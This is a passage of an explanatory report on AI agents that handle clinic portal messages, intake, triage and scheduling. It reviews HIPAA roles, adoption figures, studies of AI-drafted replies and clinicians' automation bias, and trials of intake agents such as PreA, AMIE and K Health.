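# Security and Liability of AI Agents That Handle Clinical Intake and Patient Messages

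## What do these agents do, and who handles a patient's message?

A patient-messaging or intake agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to handle what patients write or say to a clinic. Depending on the clinic's setup, it may draft a reply for a nurse to send, ask about symptoms before a visit, assess how soon someone needs care, book the appointment or pass on a prescription refill request. US hospitals adopted these tools quickly in 2025 and 2026. Anyone who can send a clinic a message or a document can supply text that the model will read, which creates a security problem. The tools also raise a liability problem because several organisations may have contributed to one reply.

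AI agents now do parts of the work of handling patients' messages and calls. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology, found that 92% of US hospitals offered secure messaging with a provider in 2024. These messages arrive through a portal, the clinic's own website or app, and someone has to sort them. Duke's endocrinology division receives hundreds each week, many of them administrative. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, describes a nurse-led team there that intercepts every message, answers some and forwards the rest, which reduced the doctors' workload but moved much of the work to the nurses. Telephone calls also need sorting. At one Cleveland Clinic health centre, operators compare a caller's symptoms with a list of key words. They send callers with chest pain or loss of vision straight to a hotline and put those with less urgent symptoms on a nurse's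 call-back schedule.

### What makes software an agent

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can look up records, send messages or book visits as well as write text. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a 2026 review, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly observes information, chooses an action, uses a tool, takes in the result and revises its next step. Fluent conversation alone does not make a system an agent. The review also ties risk to the actions a clinic allows. Software that picks among approved clinical calculators carries very different risks from software that messages patients or writes orders, though vendors may sell both as agents.

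A scripted chatbot follows prewritten branches. For example, the patient taps "refill", picks a drug from a list, and the request goes into a queue. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* describes this older automation as applying fixed logic to structured inputs, whereas an agent can work through free text and situations that nobody planned for. The script's one advantage is that the clinic can know beforehand everything it will do. Commercial products mix scripts and agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, includes fixed rules in its healthcare engineering for situations that require a person, as Kayser (2026) reported in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*.

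An ambient scribe records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. It does not answer the patient, and the clinician who was in the room can compare the draft with what happened. But Epic (2026), the largest US vendor of electronic health records, already sells a scribe that also queues up orders based on the conversation.

Most clinic agents do one or more of five jobs:

- They draft replies to portal messages.
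- They carry out intake, which means collecting a patient's symptoms, history and administrative details before a clinician acts. Epic's assistant for patients, Emmie, converses with them before a visit in MyChart, Epic's portal. Its assistant for clinicians, Art, then helps to turn the exchange into a list of topics for the doctor. In August 2026 this was live at one health system, Ochsner Health, and with five physicians elsewhere, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).
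- They perform triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where.
- They schedule, move and cancel visits.
- They handle refills, which can mean anything from noting down the request to renewing the prescription.

### How much a person checks

Clinics can give the same software very different amounts of independence. *From chat to act*, an article on agents in rheumatology, describes a spectrum from full autonomy in well-defined tasks to explicit human approval of critical actions. Most arrangements for handling patient messages fall into three levels of independence.

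- **A person approves each output.** At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston hospital system, Art drafts a plain-language note about a test result, and the clinician can review, edit and personalise it.
- **A person checks a sample afterwards.** The agent's output takes effect at once and staff read some of it later. Amazon's chief clinical AI officer, Will Kimbrough, described something close to this for the company's Health AI assistant: ongoing human clinical review, plus other AI systems that monitor conversations for unsafe replies.
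- **Nobody checks routine cases.** The agent finishes the task, and only exceptions reach a person through escalation, the handing over of a case to staff. Sending a link to reset a portal password is a typical example.

One product can work at several of these degrees at once. According to its product page, AWS's *Amazon Connect Health*, a set of agents that answer patients' phone calls among other things, lets each health system choose whether the agent books a visit directly or passes the patient's preferences to staff. A clinic therefore has to decide for each action whether a human reviews the agent's work. Prescribing is the most sensitive of these actions, and a state pilot in Utah, discussed in a later section, lets an AI system renew some prescriptions.

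### One message, step by step

In an invented case, a 67-year-old woman writes through her clinic's portal that she is nearly out of amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, and asks for a refill. She adds that her ankles have been swollen in the evenings for about two weeks, and she attaches a PDF that an urgent care centre gave her on a recent trip.

Ankle swelling is a well-known side effect of amlodipine and is often harmless, but new swelling can also be a sign of heart or kidney trouble, so a clinician would want to ask a few questions before authorising another three months of tablets.

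The record system stores the message and the PDF and passes them to the agent. Before the model runs, ordinary software assembles its input. This would normally include the clinic's standing instructions, the patient's message, the text of the PDF and some of her chart (the medication list, allergies, recent blood-pressure readings and perhaps the note from her last visit). The clinic wrote some of this input, the patient wrote some, and a stranger at an urgent care centre wrote the rest.

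The model then produces either text for a person or a request to use a tool. A tool request is a short structured instruction, for instance to fetch the date of the last refill. Separate software checks that the agent has permission, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model runs again. In an example design for appointment scheduling, AWS gives its agents tools to access appointment schedules, patient preferences and clinicians' availability, and a memory of past interactions. An agent for refills would also need the medication list and the refill queue, and probably the outgoing mailbox. A mistake reaches a nurse first if the agent can only search the chart and save a draft, but it goes directly to the patient and the pharmacy if the agent can also send messages and submit prescriptions.

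After a few rounds, the agent writes its results into the chart. A careful set-up would leave a refill request awaiting a signature, a task for the triage nurse that lists the swelling first, a short summary of the message, and the PDF filed among outside records. The draft reply would tell the patient that a nurse will call about her ankles. A careless set-up would renew the drug and tell her that the tablets will be ready on Thursday. Its summary might read "refill request, completed", and the swelling would then appear only in the original message, which nobody may have a reason to open again. The summary stays in the chart, where the next clinician or agent will probably treat it as part of the patient's history.

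People can step in at several points along the way:

- Staff can take the message before the agent does, if the clinic routes certain symptoms to them.
- A nurse or doctor can correct the draft or decline to sign the refill.
- The agent can escalate.
- The pharmacist sees the prescription before the patient gets the drug.
- A reviewer may come across the case in next week's sample.
- The patient can write back that nobody has answered her about the swelling.

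Under AWS's published rules for its telephone agents, patients can request refills and renewals from the agent. Requests for controlled substances and consultations about medication always go to a pharmacist, and clinical questions and time-sensitive calls go to a person. But amlodipine is not a controlled substance, and the woman in the example mentioned her ankles only in passing, without asking about them. A nurse will hear about them only if the software treats the remark as a clinical matter, which a list of excluded topics cannot guarantee.

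### The parties, and what HIPAA calls them

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, is the main US law on the privacy and security of health data. It binds organisations according to their role, so it helps to identify which organisations handle the refill message.

| Party | Part in the refill message | Usual position under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Writes the message and attaches the PDF | The person whose information the law protects |
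| Clinic | Runs the portal, sets the agent's rules, signs the prescription | Covered entity |
| Record-system vendor | Supplies and often hosts the chart and the portal | Business associate |
| Agent vendor | Builds the loop, the tools and the escalation rules | Business associate |
| Model provider | Runs the language model | Business associate, if patient information reaches it |

A covered entity is a health plan, a clearinghouse that converts billing data between formats, or a health care provider. HHS, the federal health department, counts doctors, clinics and pharmacies as providers only if they send information electronically for certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. A business associate is, roughly, a contractor that handles protected health information for a covered entity. The two must have a written contract that sets out the work and requires the contractor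 to protect the data. Business associates are also directly liable under some HIPAA rules. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that using AI does not change any of this.

The federal definition of protected health information, in eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, covers identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care, in any form. The refill request qualifies, and so does the PDF once the clinic has it.

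Under the same definitions, a company that receives or stores protected health information on behalf of a business associate becomes a business associate too. HHS guidance of October 2016, summarised by the law firm Mintz (2016), applied this rule to cloud companies that process patient data for another contractor. The guidance came years before hospitals bought language models, but the same reasoning applies to model providers. If the agent vendor sends the woman's message to another company's model, that company is handling her information on the vendor's behalf. A developer that only supplies a model for the clinic to run on its own machines receives none of her information and would seem to fall outside the definition.

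The pharmacy needs no such contract to receive the prescription, because the definition of a business associate excludes providers who receive information to treat the patient. A company that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate has no HIPAA duties. That would normally include the maker of a consumer chatbot that the patient pastes the same message into at home.

One firm often fills several of these roles. Epic supplies the record system and the agents that work inside it. Amazon sells agents to clinics and has owned the primary care provider One Medical since 2023. Clinics are also starting to become makers. Epic's Agent Factory lets them build their own agents without writing code, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027. These overlaps make it harder to say whose error it was when an agent causes harm.

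### How widely clinics use them

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) provides the best national figures, from a survey of 2,203 hospitals weighted to represent the whole country. Between April and October 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. Ambient scribes were the most common use, at 73%, while 42% of hospitals generated portal messages with AI and 32% had a chatbot for patients. Hospitals also used AI in scheduling (53%), although the survey classed that as predictive software, which need not involve a language model.

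Among hospitals that generate portal messages, 77% rely only on their record-system vendor for the tool, while 83% of hospitals with a patient-facing chatbot rely only on other sources.

These figures count a hospital as a user even if only a few of its clinicians have the tool. Physicians report lower use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, fielded in January and February, 19% of physicians said they used AI to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9% in 2024. Neither survey separates agents that act from software that only drafts, and both predate most of the products released in 2026.

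The figures for those newer products come from vendors and their customers. Fierce Healthcare reported that Epic holds 43.7% of the market for hospital record systems. Epic says more than 85% of its customers use its AI in some form, including billing tools. Ask Emmie, which answers patients' health questions in MyChart using their records as context, first went live at Sutter Health in March 2026. Ochsner Health, a later adopter, reported saving more than 1,000 hours of call-centre time over ten months. Ask Emmie had been live for only about five months when Ochsner reported this, so the total presumably includes earlier features.

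Amazon Connect Health has expanded fastest in handling phone calls. When it launched in March 2026, the identity check was its only tool for callers that was ready for general use, and appointment booking was still in preview, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Connect Health, Agentic AI Built for Healthcare* (2026). On November 17, AWS announced that the agents could handle routine inbound calls from start to finish, at any hour. A patient can book a visit, request a refill and ask about parking in one conversation. AWS says routine requests like these make up as much as 60% of patients' calls. It also says the agents give no clinical advice and transfer callers who have an urgent concern, grow frustrated or ask for a person.

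Most of the results AWS cites concern the identity check. AWS says that at UC San Diego Health, the product cut about a minute from calls that had averaged four minutes, freeing about 630 staff hours a week. At a minute per call, that implies about 38,000 calls a week. Temple Health in Philadelphia went live in June, and its agent now verifies patients on thousands of calls a week. Temple is only now adding prescription requests, so its experience so far is limited to identity checks, the easiest part of the call.

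Duke Cancer Institute has gone further and used an AI agent for triage. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on December 3 that the centre will put an AI voice agent on the nurse triage line at all eight of its sites in North Carolina. In a pilot, the proportion of callers who went straight through to a triage nurse fell by almost two-thirds. That drop measures workload, but it doesn't show whether the agent correctly dealt with minor calls or held back some that a nurse needed to hear.

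## How good are AI-drafted replies to patients, and do clinicians catch the errors?

Health systems began testing AI-drafted replies to patients' portal messages in 2023, so there are now several years of published results. In nearly all of these tests, a clinician read the draft before the patient did, so safety depends on how often drafts contain errors and how often clinicians catch them.

### How the tool writes a draft

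The drafting tool is built into the inbox of the clinic's record system. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes Epic's version, which clinicians in 14 specialties at a large Dutch academic hospital used for 16 weeks, from March to June 2024. When a message arrived, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo categorized it as general questions, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, or set of written instructions. The software added the patient's message and selected chart data to the prompt, such as age, allergies, current drugs and future appointments, and GPT-4, a more capable model, wrote the draft. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank reply. Clinicians had to open a draft before they could send it.

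The hospital's team revised the prompts three to six times and tried each version on at least 20 old messages per category. Six physicians then tested the tool for three months in a dummy record system. After that, the prompts did not change, and every specialty used the same ones. The clinicians who used the tool could not see the prompts, and an agreement with Epic prevents the hospital from publishing them.

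A hundred clinicians sent 919 replies during the study and began 58% of them from the AI draft, but that figure overstates how much AI text reached patients. In more than half of those cases, the final message matched less than 10% of the draft's wording, probably because the clinician had deleted nearly all of it. Only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, matched 10% or more. Use varied widely by specialty, with clinicians starting from the draft for all 27 replies in orthopaedics but only 21% of those in oncology.

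The drafts did not save significant time. The median reply took 153 seconds when clinicians kept a meaningful part of the draft and 157 seconds when they started from a blank page. Writing was about 14 seconds faster with a draft, but clinicians spent about 19 seconds longer reading before they began. Replies that used a draft were also longer, at 54 words against 34. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the results as a sign of safe use, but they measured wording and time, not errors.

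### How often clinicians use the drafts

US hospitals have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 US studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. Most used simulated or de-identified messages. The live trials mainly paired Epic's inbox with GPT-4. Clinicians in those trials used few of the drafts and edited almost all of those they used. Many felt the tool lightened their work, even where measured time savings were inconsistent.

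*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an early rollout at Stanford, where 162 clinicians received GPT-4 drafts and used about 20% of them. The time they spent reading and replying did not change, but their scores for task load and exhaustion fell. In another early rollout, at UC San Diego, physicians with access to GPT-4 drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they sent longer messages, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The San Diego paper, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024), reproduces some of the drafts. One took 103 words to tell a patient with elbow pain that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary, that the test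 results had not arrived and that the patient could book another appointment; the physician sent a 59-word reply instead.

A larger rollout in New York had nearly the same rate of use. It covered more than 55,000 messages from October 2023 to August 2024, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The 75 staff in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used 19.4% of the drafts, and better prompts raised the share from 12% to 20%. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never got one, so staff had more text to read. The drafts cut response times by about 20 seconds per message, or 7%, but reviewing them may cancel the gain, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

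One reason for the low use is that the drafts often don't contain what the clinician wants to say. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts, sentence by sentence, with careful replies that paid clinicians wrote to 300 real messages from primary care patients. Without special training or guidance, small models that a hospital could run on its own machines covered on average 26% of what the clinicians had written. Only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything in the clinicians' replies. The drafts matched the replies much better on broad themes, such as giving a medical assessment or explaining a clinic policy. These models are far smaller than the ones in commercial tools, and a draft can differ from one clinician's reply and still be good.

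The models were particularly weak at asking patients questions. A good reply to the woman in the earlier example, who mentioned swollen ankles in a refill request, would consist mostly of questions. The nurse needs to know whether the patient is short of breath and whether one leg is worse than the other, and would not learn this by sending a friendly paragraph about the side effects of amlodipine.

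### How good the drafts are

Clinicians have rated some newer systems much higher than Epic's tool. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) used 51 messages that patients sent to Mayo Clinic's radiation oncology department between January and March 2026. Six clinicians rated three drafts for each message without knowing which system wrote each one.

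| System | Overall quality (1 to 5, higher is better) | Editing needed (1 to 4, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's drafting tool | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| Mayo's system with GPT-4.1 | 4.27 | 1.46 |
| Mayo's system with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.39 | 1.41 |

The raters thought about 70% of the drafts from Mayo's two systems needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. Epic's drafts also became less complete as the messages got harder, while the completeness of Mayo's drafts barely fell. Differences in data access may explain the gap as much as differences between the models, because Mayo's systems could search the hospital's record and a separate radiotherapy database, whereas Epic's tool worked from selected chart data.

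These scores warrant caution for two reasons. Cao and colleagues excluded messages that depended on an attached image or document, which clinics cannot do. The six raters, all clinicians with the chart open, also agreed only weakly on which drafts were correct (a weighted kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so any published error rate depends partly on who did the rating. The study did not establish that even the better drafts were clinically safe, and newer models have since replaced both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

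The best data on errors in routine use come from Stanford. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 146,681 sets, each containing a patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's final reply, from about three months in late 2024 and early 2025. They built a checker based on a language model and ran two versions of it on 1,570 of the drafts. One version found at least one error in 350 drafts and the other in 307. A physician then reviewed 100 of the drafts and found errors in 57, mostly errors of clinical reasoning.

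The 57% is not the error rate for all drafts, because the researchers chose half of the 100 from those the checker had flagged. Even if all 50 flagged drafts contained errors, 7 of the 50 unflagged ones, or 14%, must have contained them too. Across all 1,570 drafts, that gives a rough lower bound of about 30% with at least one error. The sample is small, and only one physician marked it. The list of possible errors also included faults as mild as a message being too short, so most of these errors would not have hurt anyone.

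An older simulation, from Boston, looked specifically at harm. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, used GPT-4 to help write 100 realistic but invented cases of cancer patients, each with a portal message. Six oncologists first answered 26 messages each on their own. They then edited GPT-4's drafts for 26 others, without being told where the drafts came from, and judged what would happen if the patient received each draft unedited. This gave 156 judgements:

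- The oncologists found 91 drafts (58%) acceptable without any change.
- They thought 11 (7.1%) could cause severe harm.
- They thought one (0.6%) could cause death.

The study later appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* with the same percentages, according to *Mass General Brigham* in Becker's Hospital Review. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model with proper access to the chart would probably write fewer dangerous drafts. However, the 7.1% includes only the dangers that the oncologists noticed.

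### Do clinicians catch the errors?

The same oncologists made the heaviest edits to the drafts they considered harmful, but their edited replies stayed close to what GPT-4 had written. Replies they wrote unaided averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for the drafts and 160 for the edited versions. Oncologists who wrote unaided were also more likely to tell the patient to come in, or to say what they themselves would do next. They recommended urgent evaluation less often when they had drafts, although this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two sets of replies that Chen and colleagues analysed. An edited reply may contain no false statements and still leave out the advice to come in today.

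Psychologists call this reliance on the machine automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. According to the report, this happens because people take mental shortcuts and may believe the system's judgement is better than their own.

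In medicine, the clearest measurement of clinicians' bias toward accepting AI suggestions comes from mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Reading a mammogram is not much like checking a drafted reply, and the experiment had an unusually high rate of errors, but it shows that expertise reduces the bias without removing it.

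Doctors show the same habit when they edit replies to patients. In mid-2025, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery (*Editing with AI*, 2025). For each question, surgeons wrote one answer from scratch, edited another from a GPT-4o draft, and revised a third by giving the model instructions. When they edited the drafts themselves, they changed only 34 of the 144. They corrected some real errors, such as a statement that no needle goes into the eye during the operation. But one surgeon left in the advice to wait a week before washing one's hair, although he tells his own patients to wait two, because the draft was "not completely wrong".

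In that study, surgeons took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer and 28 seconds to deal with a draft. When they changed a draft, they took 50 seconds, which suggests that nearly all the time saved came from drafts they left alone. A clinic that expects drafts to save time is therefore relying on its clinicians to accept most of them as written.

But the drafts also improved the answers. When the surgeons rated each other's work without knowing how it had been produced, they scored the answers based on drafts as more accurate and more complete than those written from scratch. They gave 7 harmful ratings to the edited drafts and 14 to the unaided answers. Busy doctors often write short replies that leave things out, and their replies sometimes arrive late. A fair test of an AI draft would compare it with the reply the patient would otherwise have received.

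None of these studies could measure what share of errors gets past review, because nobody knew beforehand how many errors the drafts contained. To measure that, researchers have to plant the errors themselves, as Biro and colleagues did in a simulation with primary care physicians, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They did about equally badly on false statements and on missing information. A newer model would not change this result much, since the experiment tested the physicians, not the software that wrote the drafts. In practice, physicians might read more carefully when a real patient is waiting, or less carefully at the end of a long day with many messages still to answer.

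Two possible remedies have had mixed results. One is for the software to withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who were making treatment decisions, not writing replies. Inaccurate AI predictions lowered their accuracy, and withholding those predictions partly restored it. But the clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, possibly because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

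The other remedy is a second AI that checks the first. Fox and colleagues tested such checkers on clinical notes, some with a fact removed and others with something added or altered. They measured how often a checker scored the flawed note below the correct one, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the checkers did so 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered content but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. Results improved when the checker listed the facts from the visit and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the most sensitive version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones.

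The Stanford checker, which worked on real draft replies, found 29% of the specific errors that the physician had marked. That rose to 58% when the researchers also showed it how clinicians had answered similar past messages. Even then, more than half of the errors it reported were ones the physician had not marked, so a clinic using it would have to read through many false alarms.

### An illustration with 1,000 drafts

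The following calculation is an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose that 7% of drafts contain an error that could seriously harm the patient, as in the Boston simulation, and that clinicians miss 70% of errors, which is close to the result with planted errors. If clinicians use all 1,000 drafts, then:

1,000 × 0.07 = 70 drafts with a dangerous error

70 × 0.70 = 49 dangerous errors that reach patients

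At Stanford's volume in late 2024, 1,000 drafts was less than a day's work.

The true number is probably much lower, because clinicians discard most drafts and may well notice dangerous errors more often than ordinary ones. The two rates also come from different studies. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The 1% error rate and the 90% miss rate are hypothetical, and represent a better model and a clinician who has come to trust it.

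| Assumption | Drafts used | Dangerous errors | Missed by the clinician | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, every draft used | 1,000 | 7% | 70% | 49 |
| Older model, one draft in five used | 200 | 7% | 70% | about 10 |
| Better model, every draft used | 1,000 | 1% | 70% | 7 |
| Better model, every draft used, less careful reader | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 9 |

In the second and fourth rows, an unreliable tool that clinicians mostly ignore could let through about as many dangerous errors as a much better one that they trust. The better tool would help with five times as many replies, so each patient would be safer, but the clinic would not necessarily see fewer incidents. Clinics could measure how often their clinicians miss errors by occasionally planting a few in drafts and stopping those drafts before they go out. Counting how many drafts clinicians edit is not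 enough, because an unedited draft may be a good one or one that nobody read closely. The section on liability discusses whether approving a draft makes a clinician legally responsible for it.

### What patients think

Patients tend to like AI-written replies. In the largest survey in the review by Hu and colleagues, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee judged replies to three invented messages, of low, medium and high seriousness. They preferred the replies written by GPT-3.5 to those written by physicians at every level of seriousness, whether or not they knew that AI was involved, although being told reduced their satisfaction slightly. Two physicians had lightly edited the AI replies beforehand, so the survey measured opinions of reviewed text, not of an agent working alone.

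Smaller studies in the same review suggest that labelling an answer as human or AI affects how people rate it. Volunteers who read answers about prostate problems generally preferred the chatbots' answers, but they rated answers labelled as human higher for empathy. In another survey, 392 people correctly distinguished AI replies from human ones about 65% of the time. Their trust in chatbots was weakly positive and fell as the medical task became more complex. All of these studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and most asked people about invented or borrowed messages, not their own care.

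Guo and colleagues found that people widely regard disclosure as necessary for trust, even though it lowers satisfaction somewhat. State law sometimes requires it, as a later section explains. The San Diego draft about the sore elbow ended with a statement that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that a named person had reviewed and edited it. The 1,455 respondents preferred the shortest of several such statements.

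## What is known about agents that take histories, triage patients and book visits?

An agent that takes a history or answers the phone deals with the patient directly, whereas a drafted reply waits in an inbox until a clinician opens it. If the agent skips a question or misjudges how urgent a problem is, staff may see only the result. Researchers have tested intake agents on real patients, once in a large randomised trial, but most triage studies use written test cases, and the published numbers on phone and scheduling agents come from vendors and their customers.

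### Intake

Diagnosis depends heavily on a good history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors read the referral letters of 80 new outpatients and took their histories. In 66 cases, their diagnosis at that point matched the one eventually accepted.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of an intake agent, which took place at two hospitals in western China. The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients and carers to three groups and analysed 2,069 of them. One group used a chatbot called PreA on their phones before seeing a specialist, another used it with help from a staff member, and the third saw the specialist without using it. PreA asked questions for about nine turns, then wrote the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses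 and suggested tests.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA without help from staff and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it, a reduction of 28.7%. Help from staff made no difference to consultation length. The specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's reports than the usual ones, so they saved a little over a minute per patient overall. Patients spent three and a half minutes using PreA. They rated ease of communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 among patients who had not used it.

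The trial's control was weak because specialists in that group received a report that gave only the patient's age and sex. The trial therefore doesn't show how PreA compares with a nurse's intake or a paper questionnaire. Patients knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings. The planned outcomes covered time, workload, ratings and the content of doctors' notes, but not missed diagnoses or harm.

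Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists were simply adopting PreA's suggestions. They trained a classifier to tell the clinical notes of PreA patients from those of other patients, and it did no better than chance. This is mildly reassuring about automation bias, but it also means the trial found no sign that PreA improved doctors' decisions.

Google's chatbot AMIE has had a smaller and much more cautious test. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston who already had urgent care appointments. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who then received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every conversation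 through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient seemed distressed or at risk.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. They added something three times: once to ask further questions to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as a future one. Zero stops in 100 conversations is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also at low risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. The study therefore could not test whether AMIE would send a real patient to the emergency department when necessary.

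Eight weeks after the visits, three doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from the chart. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first for 56% of the 98 patients who had seen their clinician, and among its first seven for 90%. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the clinicians' overall, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient and could also read AMIE's transcript.

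In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they reported that they had no chance to look at the transcript or summary before the visit. The study team emailed both documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so a better integrated product might avoid the problem.

Few clinics could afford to have a physician watch every conversation. Brodeur and colleagues mention a cheaper arrangement at the health company Alan. Its chatbot, Mo, answers patients immediately, and a physician must rate each reply within 15 minutes. This review could limit the damage from a bad answer if the patient hasn't already acted on it.

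The third study, from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, is *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025). It examined 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic in June and July 2024. The intake software, made by K Health, combines statistical models trained on patient records with medical rules, an older kind of AI than a language model. It asks about 25 questions in five minutes, then gives the physician a list of likely diagnoses and suggests treatment, tests or referrals.

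Experts rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' final decisions in 67.1%. They considered 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while physicians adapted better when new information came up during the call. It is unclear how much the AI influenced the physicians, who had to scroll down to see its advice.

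Two features of the study favoured the software. The experts knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health, which paid for the study, employed people who carried out the reviews. The software also withholds its advice when a patient's chance of needing an emergency department falls in a middle range. This is a sensible safeguard, but it removed 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, the ones where urgency was hardest to judge.

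| | PreA, China | AMIE, Boston | K Health, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | One group, no control | Review of past visits |
| Size | 2,069 people | 100 patients | 461 visits |
| Comparison | Usual visit, with a report of age and sex only | Clinicians' diagnoses and plans | Physicians' final decisions |
| Safety findings | Harm was not a planned outcome | No conversations stopped | 2.8% of AI recommendations potentially harmful, 4.6% of physicians' decisions |
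| Funding or company ties | Some author affiliations at Tencent | Funded by Alphabet, Google's parent | Funded by K Health |

None of the three studies measured how often the agent missed what the patient most wanted to discuss. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, propose making this the main test of an intake agent. Researchers would ask patients separately what they hoped to discuss, then check whether those concerns appeared in the agent's questions and summary. A question's wording can matter, and an agent could always ask whether there is "something else" to discuss. In an older study that Sorin and Klang describe, family physicians who asked this left fewer concerns unaddressed than before, and visits took no longer.

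### Why a model can do well alone and badly with a patient

Triage is hard to study in live use because emergencies are rare and letting an agent miss one would be unethical. Researchers therefore usually give a model a written case and compare its advice with doctors' advice. The best evidence that this method can mislead comes from research at Oxford.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in one of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

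When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, so some information was lost before the models answered. Many participants then left the correct suggestion out of their final answer.

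In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The doctor who writes a test case has already decided which facts matter. The woman with swollen ankles in the earlier example might not mention that she now sleeps propped up on three pillows, because she has no reason to connect this with her ankles. A written version of her case would include the pillows, since they suggest heart failure, and a model would probably recognize the sign. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls this difference between what a patient says and what a model needs the preformulation gap, which doctors close by taking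 a history.

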